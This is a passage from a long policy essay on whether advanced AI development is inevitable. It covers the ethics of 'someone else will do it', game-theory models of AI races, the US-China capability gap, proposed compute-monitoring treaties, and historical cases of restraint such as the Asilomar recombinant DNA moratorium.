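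Amodei's proposals also assume that few can build frontier AI. The chip export controls he supports make sense only if computing power is scarce and a few suppliers control it. If so, governments could also restrict it to slow development at home, even if powerful AI can, as he writes, almost be said to "emerge spontaneously" from data and computing power.

The best defence is that the scarcity won't last. Suppose the cost of building a system with a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. A system that costs $100 billion today would cost about $1.2 billion in four years, which hundreds of companies could afford. Amodei likewise thinks chip controls can't work for more than a few years, because China will learn to make its own chips. So restraint by a handful of companies might delay such systems by years, but probably not decades. The cost falls partly because of research at the leading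 companies, so it would fall more slowly if they slowed down.

### What a delay is worth

Even if someone is certain to build superintelligence, the timing matters. Borretti compares concluding that we may as well build it now to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" He suggests attaching a number of years to every claim of inevitability. Others can check a claim that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years, and that claim is much harder to defend than one about the next million years.

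Despite their title, Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers can delay a technology. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". But if a small company can hasten automation, other people's choices can presumably delay it.

They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained one, and offer this as evidence of how quickly technologies are invented once they become possible. Yet two years is as long as the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Nobody was holding back on purpose in those years, so a deliberate delay might be longer.

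One company's withdrawal would gain less time than that. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a company's withdrawal delays dangerous AI by three months. Withdrawing then lowers the chance by a quarter of a point, or 1 in 400. That is a large benefit when everyone's life is at stake. But if a more careless company takes its place and raises the chance of catastrophe by half a point, the withdrawal does harm overall. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why so many companies defend themselves by saying their rivals are worse.

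Delay also has a downside. Barnett and colleagues expect automated research to produce medical cures that would greatly extend billions of lives. Amodei has a personal reason to care about this, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The prospect of such cures is a serious reason not to slow down, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody can, because it would be just as serious a reason if AI were easy to stop.

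### "Better us than them"

The rival in Altman's 2015 email was Google, but many people now name China. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei both argue that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop it first. OpenAI has cited the same race in opposing some regulation, including rules on copyrighted material.

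Amodei also uses the argument for Anthropic, whose safety practices he hopes rivals will copy. In his November 2026 essay, he says that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for one company to influence others, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own account.

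The argument becomes less convincing when several companies use it. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, but all five will still feel entitled to build. Each new company that joins to make AI safer also adds to the competition, as OpenAI and then Anthropic did.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei would need to explain which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would result in military domination. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

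That last question is the hardest one for people who want to win the race. Who builds AI matters a great deal if the main danger is misuse by a government, but much less if nobody can control it, because then neither country would decide what it does. People who answer warnings about loss of control with "better us than them" must therefore show that their side is more likely to keep control, and good intentions don't show that.

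Some researchers also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calling that narrative "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a passage that describes the real race as mainly between American companies. China is investing heavily in AI, but a country can do that without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

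From 1935 to 1942, the physicist Leo Szilard worked hard to get research on an atomic bomb under way, largely because he feared that Germany would build one. Germany surrendered before anyone had a bomb, and the United States then used two on Japan. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* argues that a weapon's design outlasts the emergency that justified it, and that the designer can't control who uses it later. Szilard could not have known how little progress Germany would make, so his decision may still have been reasonable. But anyone who builds something dangerous to beat a rival should ask what will happen to it once the rival is gone.

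### Does "someone else will" excuse the person who does it?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in 1975, in a paper later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main case is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Most people distrust the excuse, since a hired killer could use it too. But Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

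He began with the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week the bandits have qualms. They notice that each plate holds 100 beans and that, in Glover's words, "the pleasure derived from one baked bean is below the discrimination threshold" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

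Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it. The same reasoning applies to speeding up AI. If 100 researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by 100 days, each is responsible for a lost day of preparation, although nobody would notice a single day.

The chemist's excuse is different, because if a replacement does exactly the same work, the chemist's own contribution seems to be zero. Glover answered by considering the decision's other effects. A chemist who refused could do something useful instead, make the work less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also produce what Glover called a spiral, in which each one makes the next more likely.

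He admitted that these effects are sometimes too small to matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might have little influence on anyone, and in that case Glover accepted the excuse. He thought the case would be very different for someone like Bertrand Russell, the most famous British philosopher of his day, because people paid attention to what Russell did. By that reasoning, the excuse works much better for a junior engineer at an AI company than for Altman, Musk or Amodei, because rivals, governments and investors watch their decisions.

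Glover's treatment of fairness also counts against the companies. He thought it unfair to stop helping others push a car uphill, because they then have to push harder. He didn't think it unfair to stay home on election day, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. AI development is more like the car example, because a company that races ahead makes it harder for every rival to hold back. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, adds that some people think unfairness is wrong even when it burdens nobody.

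Some people would refuse the chemist's job whatever the consequences. Glover named this attitude after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come to dominate the world, but not through him. Glover thought it put too much weight on keeping oneself free of wrongdoing. Readers who disagree with Glover can reject the inevitability argument without disputing any of its factual premises.

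A puzzle remains for people who judge actions only by their results. Suppose five companies each know that the other four will build a dangerous system. None can prevent it by stopping, so each can say that its choice changed nothing, yet together they cause a disaster. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, proposes that people should do the best they can as things stand, and should also be the sort of people who would do their part if the others would. If a company says development is inevitable, outsiders can therefore test its sincerity by asking it to state publicly the terms on which it would stop.

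### A belief that helps to make itself true

If companies race because they expect others to race, their expectation helps cause the race. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that might mistreat digital copies of human minds to keep up with competitors. If every company reasons that way, they create the competition they feared, which gives the excuse a "perversely self-fulfilling character". Amodei calls the view that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he doesn't apply the same test to his own view that nobody can stop AI development.

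The belief that AI development will go ahead anyway can help bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing a race. The belief also affects what people ask for. Leahy and Gabe have discussed moratoriums with politicians, investors and AI safety researchers. They write that too many of these people would like AGI development to stop but argue for something milder because they consider a stop infeasible. When enough people do this, politicians hear little demand for a stop, which then looks even less feasible.

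Descriptions of AI as the next step in history may have a similar effect. In a 2024 essay, Altman traced AI back to people learning to "melt sand" and make computer chips. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that this presents decisions by particular companies and investors as a natural process that nobody chose. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that treating AI's path as fixed narrows the range of policies people consider.

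Most of this is argument, and nobody has shown how much the belief that AI is inevitable has sped up its development. The best piece of evidence is Altman's email, in which he gave inevitability as a reason to found a new laboratory. By Musk's account, that laboratory accelerated AI.

Defenders can also point out that a self-fulfilling belief may still be true. If everyone expects a bank to fail and withdraws their money, it will fail, so even a customer who sees that the panic is irrational should withdraw too. Similarly, a company that stops believing in the AI race still has rivals that believe in it. But banks survive panics when governments guarantee deposits, because customers then have less reason to worry that others will withdraw. If the same is true of AI races, a credible agreement could stop the race even if no single company can.

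### Eventual invention, lone restraint and agreement

The easiest inevitability claim to defend is that superintelligence will be invented eventually. If research continues and superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it one day. Even this assumes that humanity will stay as badly coordinated as it is now. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that this will change, since a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its own path of technological development. In any case, the claim has no date attached, so it gives nobody a reason to build superintelligence this decade.

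A single company also can't prevent advanced AI by stopping, but one of the few at the frontier could probably delay it by some months and influence what others do. Whether that would be good on balance depends on who took its place. Most individual employees would have far less effect by stopping, though Coxon's resignation in September 2026 shows that even a little-known researcher can sometimes have a large influence.

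The remaining premise is that the parties can't agree to hold back together. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are reasons not to want a pause, but they don't show that one is impossible.

He had given a better reason in January, when he wrote that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal on authoritarian countries. Enforcement is a real obstacle, but his prediction about what governments will never agree to rests on incentives, and in the same essay he refused to treat arguments about incentives as proof of doom.

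Lifland proposes a plan that doesn't depend on trusting China. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. If the plan failed, the United States would lose some of its lead, and the plan would be dangerous if that lead were very short or if the US government misjudged China's actions. Still, it answers the objection that others would keep going, because the pause would end if they did.

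Some people who don't want to build AGI also have doubts about agreement. *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* rejects inevitability, yet its author doesn't think a pause on all frontier development is feasible. Barnett, by contrast, warned in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* in 2023, two years before the Mechanize essay, that governments might never lift a pause once they had imposed one. He may have changed his mind since, or he may always have thought a pause unlikely. But if a pause could last too long, economic incentives would not always defeat it.

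Agreement has therefore not been proven impossible, though it would be hard to reach and harder to enforce. A company that relies on the claim that agreement is impossible has particular reason to doubt it, because its own behaviour affects whether the claim is true. If the company lobbies against rules that would bind its rivals as well as itself, it helps create the situation it offers as an excuse.

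## Models of an AI race and the conditions for mutual restraint

Whether rivals can hold back together depends partly on what each would gain by going ahead while the others held back. Game theorists have two standard models of this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so both go ahead and end up worse off than if neither had. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather stay if the other stays, so the hunt fails only if they don't trust each other to stay.

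### One race, two games

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can race or hold back. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. The chance of disaster is 5% if both hold back and 30% if either races. In a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each developer also loses D.

If both hold back, each has a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and then a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5, minus 0.05D. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

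| A developer's situation | Expected payoff | If D = 0 | If D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 47.5 − 0.05D | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| It races alone | 63 − 0.3D | 63 | 33 |
| Both race | 35 − 0.3D | 35 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 7 − 0.3D | 7 | −23 |

When D is zero, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 63 by racing rather than 47.5 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 35 rather than 7 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 35 each, though each would get 47.5 if both held back.

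When D is 100, the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer does better by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 42.5 and racing yields 33. If the rival races, racing yields 5 and holding back yields −23. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Restraint becomes the better response to restraint when D rises above 62, the point where 47.5 − 0.05D equals 63 − 0.3D.

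If people believe a warning, their estimate of D rises. The warning could then make mutual restraint stable without a law or treaty, even if the person who gave it keeps building. But both developers have to believe it. If one still thinks D is zero, it will race, and the other's best response is to race too.

Warnings can also backfire, because the switch to restraint comes when the cost reaches 62% of the prize's value, however large the prize is. A warning that AI could be powerful enough to rule the world may raise the perceived prize as much as the perceived cost.

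Even when both developers fear disaster, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back, but the more they fear it, the less confidence they need. At D = 100, holding back is the better choice only if a developer is at least 75% sure that its rival will do the same. That threshold falls to 45% at D = 200 and to 11% at D = 1,000.

Inspections can help even if neither side fears disaster. Suppose D is zero, the two sides have agreed to hold back, and inspectors have some chance of catching a cheater before it gains an advantage. If they catch it, the other side races too, and the cheater gets 35 instead of 63. Cheating then yields less on average than keeping the agreement, as long as inspectors catch the cheater in time more than about 55% of the time.

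The numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that a developer that holds back alone does nothing to reduce the danger. If holding back alone cut the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%, it would be the better choice whatever the rival did, once D passed 270. At lower values of D, mutual restraint would be harder to sustain because racing alone would be safer, so it would need a D of about 163 rather than 62.

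### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on skimping on safety.

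A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's Nash equilibrium is the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/2e. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/2e, or zero if μ is at least 2e.

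If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at that capability divided by 1 + e, up to the maximum of 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If each team knows both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead divided by e, again up to 1. A team with a narrow lead therefore has to take large risks to keep it.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for a few sample values:

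| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does a greater role for skill. Having more teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

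Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an added reason to gamble. This is a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how close the leading companies are. It isn't an argument against inspectors, because they report whether rivals are keeping a promise, not what rivals are able to do.

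Enmity in this model and D in the earlier example both measure roughly how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. On the scale that Armstrong and colleagues used, D = 0 corresponds to an enmity of 1, and D = 100 to an enmity of 0.5. In this model, a warning that AI could kill everyone lowers enmity, because it makes losing to a rival look mild by comparison, while a warning that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe raises it. Amodei has given both warnings.

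The authors acknowledged that the model makes simplifying assumptions, including that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, that information is either perfect or absent, and that teams go straight to the equilibrium rather than adjusting over time. A larger omission for the question of a slowdown is that no team can decline to build, wait for safety research to improve, or sign an agreement. The model therefore can't show whether a pause would work, though it can show what makes a race more dangerous. The authors did suggest that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium when it was especially dangerous.

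### How far China trails

Under Amodei's rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that from 2023 to December 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

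*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a very different impression. It put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. The figures may be compatible, because a gap of a few per cent on a test can represent more than seven months of work. On Epoch's index of capabilities, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored about 5% below OpenAI's best model of that month and slightly below a model that OpenAI had released in April.

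If the lead is seven to nine months, Amodei's rule can't provide the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. That much time would have to come from another source, unless the lead is longer than it appears.

The US lead over China in AI may be larger in computing power than in research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He argued that this matters more than a few months' lead in research, because computers increasingly do the work of researchers and other workers. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years.

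China's chip supply is unlikely to close that gap soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's new chips will provide roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. The gap in installed computing power is much smaller, partly because China also uses foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and should reach 141,000 by early 2028.

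Chinese models are only months behind partly because their makers learn from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that China develops itself from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). They argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

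Suppose Chinese companies are seven months behind and progress half as fast when they have nothing to copy. If American companies stopped for a year, Chinese companies would catch up after seven months and spend the other five working at half speed. They would end up two and a half months ahead, rather than five. Nobody knows how much they would really slow down without anything to copy, but the current gap probably overstates how quickly China could take the lead from a slower United States.

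According to Parrack, the American advantage in computing power could fail if China pools its computers while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls break down. These are real risks, but American companies would keep their computers during a slowdown and could speed up again if China came close. That makes a gradual slowdown easier to defend than a promise to stop for a fixed number of years.

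### What an agreement would have to check

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would try to bring in every other country.

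The coalition would regulate training by the number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of GPT-4, which prompted the 2023 pause letter.

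Governments can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which makes it easier to detect than most secret research. Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first rely on physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for them.

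Counting chips isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do what now takes about 1,300. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

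The restrictions on research are the most troubling part of the plan. The paper expresses dislike for them and concedes that the agreement would also create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, leak sensitive information and give up America's technological lead. It argues that a race to superintelligence is worse on each count that matters, since whoever controlled such a system might have unrivalled power. That defence depends on the paper's view of the danger. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 could reasonably refuse to have governments monitor computer scientists for decades.

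If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft and its predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), both borrow from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The newer draft acknowledges that no government is ready to sign it, and suggests starting with transparency measures and building up.

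### Plans with and without China

The AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, Plan A, requires much of the same monitoring but allows development to continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The technology to monitor those centres would take one or two years to develop.

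Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use AI systems at that level, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 15,000 of every million hidden, almost a thousand times the limit in Scher's draft. The project argues that a secret programme with so little computing power would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. The deal would therefore prevent one only for a limited time. It would also become harder to enforce as chips and methods improved, until a university laboratory could train a dangerous model. And a future government might withdraw, as governments have from arms-control treaties.

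Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why China would agree to the deal. China's leaders have their own worries about AI, and China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The second reason is clever, but it makes the deal less attractive to an American president who thinks the United States is winning. The scenario assumes a wise American government, which is fair in a recommendation but doesn't solve the hardest political problem, getting such a president to agree.

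The project disagrees with Amodei over whether a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland read Amodei's November essay as implying that it could, though he noted that Amodei did not say so outright. Lifland thinks it could not, and he doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help.

They also differ about what an American pause would achieve. Amodei thinks it would give away the lead, whereas Lifland would use it to show that the United States was serious and to open negotiations. He wants a deal for either Plan A or Plan S, his name for a halt like the one in Scher's draft. If China refused, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development cautiously while trying to slow China down by other means.

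The worked example gives some support to Lifland's idea. A developer that doesn't fear disaster would lose by holding back just to appear afraid, whatever its rival did. A rival that sees a developer hold back therefore has reason to think the developer's fear is real. But the signal achieves nothing unless the rival is also afraid.

Amodei has doubts on this point. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said that without "very strong evidence of danger" both countries would have good reason to keep going, because AI has so much economic and military value. This is a claim about what the two governments believe, and evidence could change their beliefs. The summer's break-ins were some evidence of danger, but the modest agreement between Trump and Xi in September suggests that neither government has yet been frightened into doing more than sharing information.

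The disagreement therefore rests mainly on how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year is enough, Amodei's plan might work without China. If it takes ten years, his plan would need an agreement as much as Lifland's does. Since nobody knows how long it will take, it seems unwise to put off negotiating until the domestic steps are finished, and Amodei's plan doesn't require that delay.

### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

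Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thought Amodei's plan threatened both. He wrote that China already led in open-weight models and that people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

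His point about open-weight models is good, but it concerns inspection more than speed. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so rules requiring the ability to recall models would prohibit open release at any pace. Companies could slow the most advanced training and still publish weaker models. Reaching superintelligence first would be a victory only for a developer that could control it.

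Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Amodei fears that if China led, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. This is the strongest reason to limit a slowdown, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

A large lead also has dangers. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

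Other critics doubt that China is running the same race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

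According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of national strategy, concentrates on putting AI to use across industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would need to.

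This evidence is good but limited. Published plans don't reveal secret ones, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China could also change course quickly if its leaders believed that superintelligence was near. The evidence counts against the claim that China is already committed to a race, which American companies use to oppose regulation, but it doesn't show that China would hold back if the United States did.

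An agreement may depend as much on what each side believes about the other as on what is true. In the worked example with D at 100, a developer would hold back if it was 80% sure of its rival's restraint but would race if it was 70% sure. Transformer reports that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opened with a line about a race for "global dominance", and that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

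## Technologies that were held back, and those that were not

Both sides of the AI debate appeal to history. People who think restraint is hopeless often mention the atomic bomb. The 2023 pause letter cited human cloning and germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit) as technologies that society had paused. Either side can find more examples, so whether history supports restraint may depend on who picks the cases and what they count as restraint.

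### What counts as holding back

Governments and scientists can ban a technology, delay it or redirect it into a safer form. For AI, the equivalents are a prohibition on superintelligence, a pause or slowdown, and a switch to tools that leave people in control. How many technologies count as held back depends on the definition, because delays are very common but almost no ban is permanent, since a later generation can always lift it.

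In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, takes a broad view of which technologies were held back. His examples include firearms, which Japan banned for 250 years, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built. He also includes the flying shuttle, which weavers did without for five thousand years, though apparently because nobody thought of it rather than because anyone held it back. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries are a simpler explanation. His full list has about 160 candidates, and he says that many of them need much more study.

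The opposite mistake is to overlook restraint. Abandoned plans are less well known than the weapons that exist, and people tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. But if stopping a technology is taken as proof that it wasn't useful, no example can refute the claim that useful technology is never stopped.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a narrower test. Someone must have expected to gain a lot from a technology, and must have held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many candidates but only three that the group has investigated:

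- Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- Some countries have restricted nuclear power, at a cost of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

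According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the main weakness of this evidence is that it is unclear who could have collected the value. When a nuclear plant replaces a coal plant, the owner can't charge everyone nearby for the cleaner air they get, whereas an AI company can charge for its models.

The test also leaves out people's fear for their own lives. A chief executive who stops developing AI because it might kill everyone protects their own life and family too. An executive who believes the warning should therefore find stopping easier than a drug company finds giving up profit to satisfy an ethical rule.

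The four main cases below are famous ones rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often restraint works. They are more useful for showing what restraint depended on.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz gave up her plan, and that winter Berg suspended the work.

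Their restraint didn't stop anyone else. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how it created an opportunity for Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who cloned genes in bacteria in 1973 using a technique that Mertz had helped to develop. Time's *Doomsday* reports that other scientists then asked for materials to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. Up to this point, events fit the inevitability argument well.

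In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The 11 signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, admitted they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

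The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalled in an interview that fear of the dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most people there were more excited than worried about the research (Connecticut Public, 2025). *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most research resume, with physical barriers and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

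The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. It paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, and Congress never passed a law.

Commercial interests strained this system. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and later argued that it could use the patent to enforce safety. Yi finds little evidence that this worked. In early 1977, a researcher working on the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team continued to study the results after discovering the breach, though it eventually destroyed the clones. Boyer's new company, Genentech, legally avoided the guidelines and still made insulin by building an artificial insulin gene instead of copying a natural one.

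The fears turned out to be exaggerated. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. According to Distillations, the geneticist James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Still, seven months was a short time to wait while the risks were checked, and nobody in 1974 had the evidence to know that the experiments were safe.

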